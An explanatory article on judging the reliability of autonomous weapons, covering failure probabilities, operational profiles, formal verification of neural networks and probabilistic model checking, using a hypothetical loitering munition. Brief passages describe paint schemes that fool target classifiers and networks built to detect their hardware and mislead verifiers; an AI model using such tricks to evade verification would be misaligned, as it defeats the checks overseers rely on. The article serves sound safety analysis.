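# Statistical guarantees and mathematical proof as evidence of weapon reliability

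## What does it mean to say that a weapon is reliable?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, includes crude weapons such as landmines in this category, along with the close-in systems that defend against incoming missiles. Other autonomous weapons use machine learning to recognise what their sensors detect. In either case, the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when, or where, as A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The operator, and whoever approved the weapon earlier, must therefore rely on evidence about how often it goes wrong.

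Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does what its users need on a defined kind of occasion, under stated conditions. The corresponding failure probability is the chance that a defined failure occurs on one such occasion. Most of the difficulty in applying these definitions is in specifying the failure, the occasion and the conditions.

### A munition and its failures

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The ICRC notes that armed forces already use some that pick their own targets. Suppose one patrols a stretch of road. Its camera films the vehicles below, and a neural network, a program trained on labelled images, classifies each vehicle as military or not. If it classifies a vehicle as military, the munition dives into it without anyone confirming the choice.

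A munition that selects its own targets can fail in several ways. It may not attack at all, because the network takes an armoured troop carrier for a lorry or because the motor dies. It may pick the right vehicle but land twenty metres away. Or it may mistake a farmer's truck for a valid target and hit it precisely. Only the last is a misidentification, in which the weapon wrongly classifies a person or object as a valid target and engages it. (An engagement is one occasion on which a weapon applies force to a target.) The ICRC also separates a weapon's reliability in selecting a target from its accuracy in striking it. A range report that the munition lands within a metre of its aim point 99 times in 100 describes its accuracy, but doesn't show how often the aim point was on the wrong vehicle.

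Official definitions can be broader. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a "failure" as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, whatever the cause, including human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Its term "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target and unacceptable collateral damage, so a strike on the right vehicle can count as one if the blast harms too many bystanders. A figure for failures or unintended engagements cannot be used as a figure for misidentification.

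The Department adds that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. A munition that never dives will never strike a misidentified target. A designer can always reduce strikes on trucks by requiring a higher score from the network before a dive, but more troop carriers will then escape.

Some wrong strikes fit these categories badly. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its view and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, argues that a missile which destroys a civilian transmitter has behaved reliably, and that the fault lies with the people who fired it where such transmitters were operating. That may assign blame fairly, but it does not help anyone count wrong strikes, because the missile's rule equates the strongest emitter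 with an enemy radar, and in this case the strongest emitter was civilian.

So a claim of reliability needs a right answer that does not depend on what the designers built the weapon to do. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, make the point with a classifier that answers "dogs" to every picture. Nothing can shake it, and it is useless. (Their team joined university researchers with staff of the British defence ministry's laboratory.)

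For a weapon, the right answer is the target's legal status, which an image does not always show. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it does so. Two identical images taken on different days can therefore have different right answers. Zhao and colleagues assume that images with different right answers always differ by some minimum distance, measured pixel by pixel. Research on real image collections supports this assumption, but the requisitioned vehicle violates it, and no amount of training can fix that. The munition is much easier to assess if its target list includes only vehicles that are military by nature, such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. The ICRC wants a treaty to impose that restriction.

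### Failure probability and the operational profile

How often the munition misidentifies a target depends on where it is used, so no single rate answers the question. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* illustrates this with an ordinary rifle, taking reliability to mean only how seldom it jams. The rifle would probably jam least in a temperate forest, more in a tropical forest, more still in a swamp, and most in a sandy desert. A single reliability score for the rifle would leave out where it was tested.

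Software engineers handle this by writing down an operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in use. For the munition the profile describes what will pass before the camera: how many troop carriers, buses and tractors, from what angle, in what light, behind how much dust. The failure probability is then the chance of error for an input drawn at random from that profile. Zhao and colleagues write it as

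$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

Here *x* is an input, *Op(x)* is the profile (how likely that input is to come next), and *I(x)* equals 1 if the network gets the input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The integral adds up the profile's weight over all the inputs that the network gets wrong. If engineers divide the space of inputs into small regions, the integral becomes an average of the error rates in each region, weighted by how often inputs from that region occur in use. The set of inputs that the network gets wrong doesn't depend on *Op*, but without *Op* nobody can say how often those inputs will turn up.

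In a hypothetical example, the network recognises 90% of military vehicles and mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as military, and a unit launches a munition at every vehicle labelled military.

| Per 1,000 vehicles | Supply road near the front | Road out of a town |
|---|---|---|
| Military / civilian vehicles | 500 / 500 | 10 / 990 |
| Military vehicles engaged | 450 | 9 |
| Civilian vehicles engaged | 0.5 | 0.99 |
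| Labels that are wrong, of either kind | 5.05% | 0.2% |
| Engagements that are misidentifications | 1 in 901 | 1 in 10 |

The network is the same on both roads. On the road out of town it classifies 99.8% of vehicles correctly, which looks like an improvement, but one strike in ten hits a civilian vehicle. The formula can produce either of the last two rows, depending on which errors *I(x)* marks and whether the profile covers every vehicle filmed or only those attacked. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar distinction for traffic lights, where reading red as green endangers people and other mistakes only hurt performance.

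The accuracy that a developer reports from a test set is also an estimate of a failure probability, but only for the test set's own profile. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers normally collect similar amounts of training data for each category, because they want good performance on all of them and may not yet know the profile in actual use. A collection that is half military and half civilian happens to resemble the supply road, but it provides very little evidence about the other road.

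*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* also makes reliability depend on the user, since a trained marine keeps sand out of the rifle. The user has even more influence over the munition's reliability, because choosing the road and the hour of launch determines much of the profile.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system was tested and those in which it is used. If testers tested a munition over the supply road and a unit then launches it over the road out of town, the failure probability can change even though the software is the same.

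### Probability and confidence

Testers can't observe a failure probability directly, so they infer it from a finite number of trials. Suppose they run 100 independent test engagements, drawn from the profile, and find no misidentification. The true probability could still be 1% or 2%. If it were 3%, 100 engagements without a misidentification would happen in only about 5% of such tests (0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048). The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3%, a figure called the confidence bound.

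The 3% is a claim about the munition on that profile, while the 95% describes the method, which gives a false bound no more than one time in twenty. At 99% confidence, the same hundred failure-free tests give a weaker bound of about 4.5%, even though the weapon has not changed. When the estimate comes from many small regions, Zhao and colleagues instead calculate the bound by adding a margin to their best estimate. At 95% confidence, that margin is 1.645 times the estimate's standard deviation.

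A figure such as "one in a million" is incomplete without a confidence level. The US Department of Defense uses the word "confidence" more loosely. Its directive asks that testing give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and that unintended engagements fall to "acceptable levels", but it doesn't quantify either.

### Proof, model and test

A proof can support the claim that a system never fails for a stated set of inputs. Formal verification shows mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a written property for every input in that set. For the munition's network, the set might be every image that differs from one photograph of a bus by no more than a slight change to each pixel, and the property might be that the network labels none of them military. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021)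 describes the solvers that check such properties, which return a yes or a no and scale poorly to larger networks and images. A yes involves no sampling and needs no confidence level, but it covers only the images in the set and doesn't establish what share of the traffic on the road those images make up.

Calling a weapon reliable can mean that a model gives it a low probability of failure. In probabilistic model checking, engineers describe the weapon's behaviour as a series of steps, assign a probability to each, and have a program compute the chance of a bad outcome. If the network mislabels a bus as a target on one look in 100, and the munition dives only after two looks agree, the model gives a one in 10,000 chance that it dives on the bus. The arithmetic is exact, but someone had to supply the one in 100. The multiplication also assumes that a network which mislabels a bus once is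 no more likely to mislabel it again a second later, which is hard to believe.

In statistical verification, testers run the weapon, or a simulation of it, on situations drawn from the operational profile, count the failures and state a bound on the failure rate that the tests support. They do not need to understand how the network works, but they do need a profile they can defend and, if failures are rare, many trials. Dong and colleagues call testing against a profile established practice for conventional software. They judged it to be in its infancy for machine learning, where they knew of only two recent papers that did it when they wrote.

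Dong and colleagues prefer to express reliability as a probability rather than a yes or no. They hold that binary verification of extreme cases is "neither necessary nor realistically achievable", since every practical application has some acceptable level of risk. This seems right for the underwater vehicles in their case studies, but a weapon has an opponent. An enemy who discovers a paint pattern that makes the network mistake a bus for a troop carrier can put that pattern on the road every day, even though a profile of expected inputs based on last month's traffic would have given it almost no weight. A proof that covered such images would hold no matter how often the enemy produced them.

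### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, the treaties and customary rules that govern conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, but states have not agreed on rules specific to them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. On 21 November 2026, its review conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it will be legally binding, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

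Before a new weapon enters service, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether its use would, in some or all circumstances, break international law. This duty of legal review binds only parties to the Protocol, though many states regard such reviews as good practice (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*). The United States is not a party, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

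A reviewer of the munition has to ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Customary law prohibits such weapons. According to the ICRC, a weapon passes only if its users can comply with the law in all normal or expected circumstances of its use. This requires something like an operational profile, though lawyers do not use the term.

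A weapon that passes review can still be used in an unlawful attack. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. In an ICRC example similar to the case of the munition, activating an autonomous weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. A commander who used the munition on the road out of town would face the same objection.

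Finally, those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. With an unsupervised munition, they have to do nearly all of this before launch. The ICRC concludes that the rule may oblige a commander to use a different weapon if a feasible alternative would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike. Bruun and colleagues find no maximum "fail rate" expressly laid down in the law, so how much error these duties allow is a matter of interpretation.

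## What does a proof about a neural network establish?

A proof about a neural network shows that the output satisfies a condition φ for every input in a set *X*. For the munition, φ might be that the score for "military" stays below the threshold for attack. If the proof is correct, *X* contains no exception, even among the infinitely many inputs that nobody tried. Someone has to write both *X* and φ as arithmetic on the network's inputs and outputs. That is easy for a distance or a speed, but nobody knows how to write "this is a tank" as a condition on pixels. For image classifiers, researchers therefore usually let *X* be the slightly altered copies of one photograph whose correct label they know, as in the earlier bus example.

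### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and, in a very common design, passes the sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, that is, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

Suppose a toy version of the munition's network has one input, *x*, which measures how much darker or brighter a vehicle is than the road, from −1 to 1. It has two neurons and one output:

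$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The output *y* is the score for "military", and the munition attacks when *y* is 1.5 or more. The claim to prove is that *y* stays below 1.5 for every *x* from −1 to 1. A tester could try twenty values of *x* and never see a score above 1, but there would always be untested values in between.

The simplest method replaces numbers with ranges. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so after the ReLU each neuron lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this calculation doesn't prove the claim, even though the claim is true. For the score to be 2, both neurons would have to equal 1, so *x* would have to be both 1 and −1. The calculation doesn't rule this out because interval bounds treat each neuron separately and ignore that both depend on the same input.

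Splitting the first neuron into its two cases fixes this. If *x* is zero or positive, then *h*₁ = *x* and *h*₂ = 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, then *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = −*x*, so *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

It worked because the network is a plain linear formula within each case. But the number of cases can double with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case.

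### From case-splitting to linear bounds

Reluplex is also the name of the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, which handles the cases by delaying the splits. It extends SMT solvers (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), programs that search for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetical constraints. To prove a property, the user asks the solver to find a violation, which in the toy network would be an *x* between −1 and 1 with *y* at 1.5 or above. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on it, and if the solver establishes that none exists, the property holds.

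The search builds on the simplex method, a standard procedure that adjusts variables step by step until they meet a set of linear constraints. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. It lets these values temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs them during the search, splitting a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that once the program had split about 10% of the neurons, tighter bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

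Newer tools mostly use linear bound propagation. Where the interval method keeps a range for each neuron, these tools keep straight lines that lie above and below its value. For a sum *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. In the toy network this gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

The *x* cancels, and the proof needs no split. The lines succeed where the ranges failed because the lines are still functions of *x*, so one neuron's limit falls as the other's rises.

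In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, and the final bound may again be too loose. The tool then uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem in two, either by a neuron's sign or by halving the range of an input, and computes new bounds for each part. It discards every part where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the best tools in the field's annual contest combine these two techniques and run them on graphics processors.

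### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried people who had to fit it into certified avionics. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 hidden neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

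Earlier certification work had tested such a system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues objected that this cannot rule out faults between the tested points, and they wrote ten properties to prove instead. In one of them the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The set *X* contains every situation in which

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the other aircraft is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, on a nearly opposite heading;
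- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

The condition φ is that "clear of conflict" does not get the best score. The researchers used Reluplex to prove this for all 42 networks they tried, in just under eight hours of computing. The set contains infinitely many situations but covers only a brief part of any real encounter, because at those speeds the two aircraft close the 300 feet between the limits in about 0.15 seconds.

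Reluplex did not prove every property. One required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay under a fixed limit when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about four and a half days and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property that covered the full range of distances, angles and speeds. For another property, it found a counterexample, an input on which the network's output differed from the original table, and the researchers said that retraining would fix this.

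The oddest result was that one property was false for 35 of the 36 networks it applied to. The researchers then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away.

The computing time required has since fallen sharply. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, including those that Reluplex had failed to settle, within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The property held in 139 of them and failed in the other 47.

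The properties constrain which advisory the network gives in certain situations. They do not prove that following the advisories avoids a collision, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to later work.

### Larger networks and smaller sets

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It is roughly 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties that the organisers posed for VGGNet16. But a comparison of four of the competition's benchmarks shows that a network's size is a poor guide to what such a proof covers.

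| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | The set *X* | Winning tool's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within stated limits | 6 hold, 6 violated |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 hold, 47 violated |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | One photograph, with small changes to any pixel | 0 hold, 36 violated, 9 undecided |
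| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | One photograph, with small changes to some or all pixels | 18 hold |

A proof can cover every situation the designers allow for when the network is a controller with a handful of inputs, but for an image classifier it covers only one photograph and slight variations of it. The traffic-sign networks are the closest of the four to the munition's task. The most accurate of the three classified over 96% of its German test images correctly, but nobody proved anything about any of them.

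Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One set of benchmark networks sorts small colour photographs into ten categories. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 parts in 255 to each pixel classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of that size would alter the correct answer. For a network trained with a wider *X* around each photograph, allowing changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the two figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

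Researchers can also define *X* by something other than pixel changes. In another benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the tools have to prove that the classifier reads every generated version correctly. Six tools settled all 72 cases, and the property holds in 64 of them. Such variation is closer to how images vary in practice, and somebody could try the same with dust or viewing angle for the munition. The proof would cover only the dust that the generator can produce, so a tester would still have to check whether real dust looks like that.

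### What a proof implies about the failure probability

People sometimes take "proved" to mean that the failure probability is zero. It is zero if the input is certain to lie in *X* and everything that the proof takes for granted is true. Otherwise, a failure can happen only if the input falls outside *X* or one of the assumptions is false. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

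$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{input outside } X) + P(\text{an assumption is false})$$

This holds even if the two are related, for instance if the hardware is more likely to break in situations outside *X*.

The first term depends on the operational profile, so someone has to collect inputs to estimate it. Suppose a team records 10,000 inputs in the field, drawn independently from the profile, and all of them lie inside *X*. If 3 in 10,000 of all inputs fell outside *X*, a sample of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.9997 to the power of 10,000 is 0.0498). The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 in 10,000 inputs fall outside. Even if the proof and its assumptions were flawless, the bound on the failure probability would still be about 3 in 10,000, and it would have a confidence level, like any test result. A later section gives the general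 formula.

The true failure probability may be much lower than the bound, since the network can also be right about inputs outside *X*. But 10,000 test engagements without a misidentification would have given the same bound without a proof. For the drone, the benefit of the proof is that each sample takes much less work. A computer can check almost instantly whether five numbers lie within stated limits, and nobody has to establish what the right answer was.

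The inequality is true but at present of very little use for the munition. A new photograph of a different bus will almost certainly lie outside the small neighbourhood of every photograph in the developer's collection, which makes the first term close to 1.

The second term is harder to estimate. The proof depends on several assumptions, including that the sensors and the processor behave as the engineers modelled them, that the right answer for a photograph is also right for everything in its neighbourhood, and that the program which produced the proof has no relevant bug. Such a bug would be present either in every engagement or in none, so 10,000 more samples of traffic would not reveal it. If a reviewer is 99% sure that all the assumptions hold, their second term is 1%, more than thirty times the 3 in 10,000 that the sampling allowed.

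The competition offers some evidence on how far to trust the programs. Of its thirteen tools, eight gave an incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample at least once. One of them, NeuralSAT, had 94 such cases and still came fourth. α,β-CROWN had one, compared with 3,164 correct results, and it occurred on a benchmark with counterexamples deliberately hidden to catch faulty tools. The runner-up had none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

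These counts probably miss some errors. On a set of 200 properties of image classifiers, the tool ACT reported a proof for every one, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless a rival tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers of this benchmark had already removed most of the images for which they could find one. It is therefore impossible to tell from the scores whether ACT's proofs of the 77 properties that α,β-CROWN did not prove are sound. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output their proofs so that others can check them.

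Rounding can also undermine a proof. Most verification tools model exact arithmetic, but a weapon's computer rounds at every step, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such details of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. A saboteur in the supply chain might build such a network, though an honest developer would not.

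### The dispute over proving physical systems

Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs decades before anyone tried them on neural networks. Supporters usually start from Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Katz and colleagues made the same criticism of the 1.5 million simulated encounters.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea that proofs would make programs trustworthy. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which a proof is only one step, rather than by following a long chain of formal logic. Because people who verify programs have no comparable process, they argued, the proofs would not give anyone confidence. They also predicted that no sizable real program would ever pass verification, because every such program has flaws.

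A reader with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software agreed in *Letter to the Editor* (1979), saying he could not recall one occasion on which a proof of correctness would have been useful. He distinguished mistakes in writing a program from mistakes in specifying what it should do. A proof can rule out the first kind, but it takes the specification as given. The ACAS Xu property that was false for 35 networks was a mistake in the specification. The attempted proof exposed it only because the proof failed, and nobody would have noticed if the networks had satisfied the wrong property.

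The prediction about success has held up poorly, at least for narrow properties like those of VGGNet16, but the argument about confidence has held up better. In *Fetzer* (2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety, Peter Ladkin judged their description of mathematical proof pretty accurate. He added that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport had noticed the same gap a few years after them but had drawn a different conclusion about program verification. The annual competition now supplies part of what they found missing, since rival teams attack the same properties and refute one another. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running it, but a false claim that a property holds can survive until somebody happens to find an exception.

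The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that deduction cannot establish what a program will do on a machine, because a running program is a causal process. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

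The replies were angry. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer, accused him of a "gross misunderstanding" and denied that verification aims at an absolute guarantee. John McCarthy, in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), pointed out that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had each shown decades earlier how to prove a small program correct. His history is right, but it doesn't answer Fetzer's objection, because such proofs also assume that the machine carries out its instructions.

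Fetzer and his critics disagree less than their tone suggests. Fetzer was right that no deduction can bring the second term of the inequality to zero, since only observation can show whether a machine behaves as its designers modelled it. But a proof can still be worth having, as his critics argued. For the drone, it removes one source of failure from a region that engineers can describe in five numbers. The phrase "formally verified" is dangerous for weapons because readers can easily take it in the way that Fetzer attacked. If an approval file contains that phrase without stating *X*, φ and the share of field inputs that fell inside *X*, a reviewer cannot derive any failure probability from it.

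## How does probabilistic model checking compute a failure probability?

A probabilistic model checker computes the chance of a bad outcome from the chance of each step. It represents a neural network only as a table of error rates, whereas the tools in the previous section analyze the network's internals. The size of the network therefore doesn't matter, and one calculation can cover a whole flight of the munition.

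### A Markov chain for the munition

The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain. It consists of a finite set of states, including a starting state, and the probabilities of moving from each state to each of the others. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there.

In the example of the munition on the road out of town, 1% of vehicles are military. As before, the network recognises 90% of military vehicles and mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000. But the munition now takes a second look and dives only if the network classifies the vehicle as military both times. Otherwise it lets the vehicle go and waits for the next one. We assume for now that it never runs out of fuel.

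| State | Probability of an engagement or further look | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| *w*: waiting for a vehicle | First look at a civilian vehicle (0.99) | First look at a military vehicle (0.01) |
| *c*₁: first look, civilian vehicle | Second look (0.001) | Back to waiting (0.999) |
| *c*₂: second look, civilian vehicle | Wrongful engagement (0.001) | Back to waiting (0.999) |
| *m*₁: first look, military vehicle | Second look (0.9) | Back to waiting (0.1) |
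| *m*₂: second look, military vehicle | Valid engagement (0.9) | Back to waiting (0.1) |

The property to check might be "the probability of ever reaching a wrongful engagement is at most *p*". Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that a checker can either determine whether such a property holds or compute the probability itself.

For a single bus that comes into view, the answer is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. For the whole flight there is one linear equation per state. Let each letter stand for the probability that a flight now in that state ends in a wrongful engagement:

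$$w = 0.99\,c_1 + 0.01\,m_1$$

$$c_1 = 0.001\,c_2 + 0.999\,w, \qquad c_2 = 0.001 + 0.999\,w$$

$$m_1 = 0.9\,m_2 + 0.1\,w, \qquad m_2 = 0.1\,w$$

Substituting the lower equations into the first gives *w* = 0.00000099 / 0.00810099, which is about 0.000122, or 1 in 8,183. Every flight in this model ends in a strike, so *w* is also the share of engagements that are misidentifications, compared with 1 in 10 for a single look.

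The weapon's failure probability is one in a million per vehicle inspected but 1 in 8,183 per engagement, because the munition inspects about 122 civilian vehicles for every strike and each inspection is another chance of failure. Anyone who quotes "one in a million" in an approval file therefore has to state whether the figure is per vehicle inspected or per engagement.

### Why the checker needs an upper bound as well

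Five equations are easy to solve by hand, but real models grow quickly. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which the players pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard, and the full game has around 22,500 states. For large models, model checkers commonly use value iteration. The checker sets every unknown probability to zero, puts these values into the right-hand sides of the equations to get new ones, and repeats. After *k* rounds it has the probability of reaching the bad state within *k* steps, which rises towards the true answer as *k* increases.

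The difficulty is knowing when to stop. In the munition's chain, the first round changes only *c*₂, to 0.001. The second raises *c*₁ to one in a million, and the third raises *w* to 0.99 in a million. A program that stops when every value changes by less than one in a million would stop after the third round, with an answer 123 times too low.

Established tools have made mistakes of this kind. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran two of them, PRISM and Storm, on a small model whose correct answer is 0.75. The standard method in both tools returned 0.7248, even with the precision set to one in a million.

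Interval iteration fixes this by running a second calculation that starts at one and decreases. The true probability always lies between the two results, so the program can stop when they are close enough. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, this took roughly 300,000 rounds. Their method also gives safe upper and lower bounds, and on many practical models it was about 20% faster on average.

An absolute error of one in a million is too large to be a useful stopping point when the failure probability is itself near one in a million. The version of interval iteration in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) instead stops when the upper and lower bounds differ by a small fraction of their value, often a thousandth or a millionth.

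### Adding an enemy

Analysts can't sensibly assign a probability to some steps, such as an enemy's next move. A Markov decision process represents such a step as a state with several possible actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing among these actions. The checker computes the highest or lowest probability of failure over all possible policies, so analysts don't have to guess which one the enemy will follow.

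Suppose the enemy decides whether the next vehicle on the road is civilian or military. The first equation becomes *w* = max(*c*₁, *m*₁). The worst policy is to keep every military vehicle off the road, which gives *w* = 0.000001 + 0.999999*w*, whose only solution is *w* = 1. The failure probability is 1 because a munition with unlimited fuel would keep inspecting civilian vehicles until it mistook one for a target.

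With enough fuel to inspect 1,000 vehicles, the chance of a wrongful strike falls to about 1 in 1,000 per flight. But any strike would still be a misidentification. To include the fuel, the model needs a separate copy of each state for each amount of fuel left, which is one reason such models become so large.

### Two looks at the same bus

The one in a million again treats the two looks as independent, although they use the same network and the same camera.

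Suppose instead that one bus in 10,000 has a paint scheme that fools the network every time, while on any other bus each look errs independently 9 times in 10,000. Each look is still wrong about once in 1,000, so a test on single images would show no difference. About a tenth of the errors are now common to both looks, and the probability that both are wrong is

$$0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.0009^2 \approx 0.000101$$

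That is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than before. On the road out of town, 1 strike in 82 would hit a civilian vehicle. A third look would bring the error on a bus down to one in a billion if the looks were independent, but with the deceptive paint scheme the error stays at about one in 10,000.

A Markov chain can represent this dependence if the analyst splits "civilian vehicle" into two states, one for ordinary vehicles and one for deceptive ones. The checker then computes the failure probability as usual. But someone has to know that deceptive vehicles exist and how common they are. An analyst who uses one state for both kinds has assumed independence, perhaps without noticing.

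### TaxiNet, a network that steers aircraft

The error rates for a neural network usually come from its confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each possible answer for each true category in a set of labelled test images. Dividing each count by the total for its true category gives the probabilities used in a Markov chain.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The researchers sorted the distances into five classes and the angles into three, and counted the answers on 11,108 images. For the angle they found:

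| True direction (images) | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They then replaced the camera and the network with these tables and added simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement. PRISM calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

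The published model is small enough that a reader can work through the first two moves by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.266, misreadings of its distance or angle cause the controller to turn it right. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, and the controller turns it right again with probability 0.037, mostly because the network classifies its direction as left. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0098, so the aircraft has turned too far after two moves in about 1% of cases.

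Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with mistakes. If an image fails the check, the system takes another. About 82% of the images passed, and TaxiNet read the angle correctly on 76% of those, up from 70%. With these better figures, the same two-move calculation gives 0.43%.

The study showed that a checker can handle a large vision network quickly. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps with the safeguard. The results assume that the test images are representative, that conditions do not change, and that errors in distance and angle are independent. The researchers stated most of these assumptions.

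The safeguard makes the problem of repeated looks worse. The system gives up after ten failures in a row. In the model, each new image fails the check with probability 0.179, whatever happened to the one before, so the probability of ten straight failures is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun or a dirty lens caused the first failure, the next nine images will probably fail too.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

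TaxiNet never misclassified "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, so the table lists the error rate as 0% and the error cannot occur in the model. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.18%. Likewise, if a munition's network made no mistakes in a modest test, its computed probability of misidentification would be exactly zero.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to carry such uncertainty through to the result, but their tool could not get beyond four steps within two hours. Newer work mostly uses interval Markov models, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The checker looks for the values within these ranges that make failure most likely and those that make it least likely.

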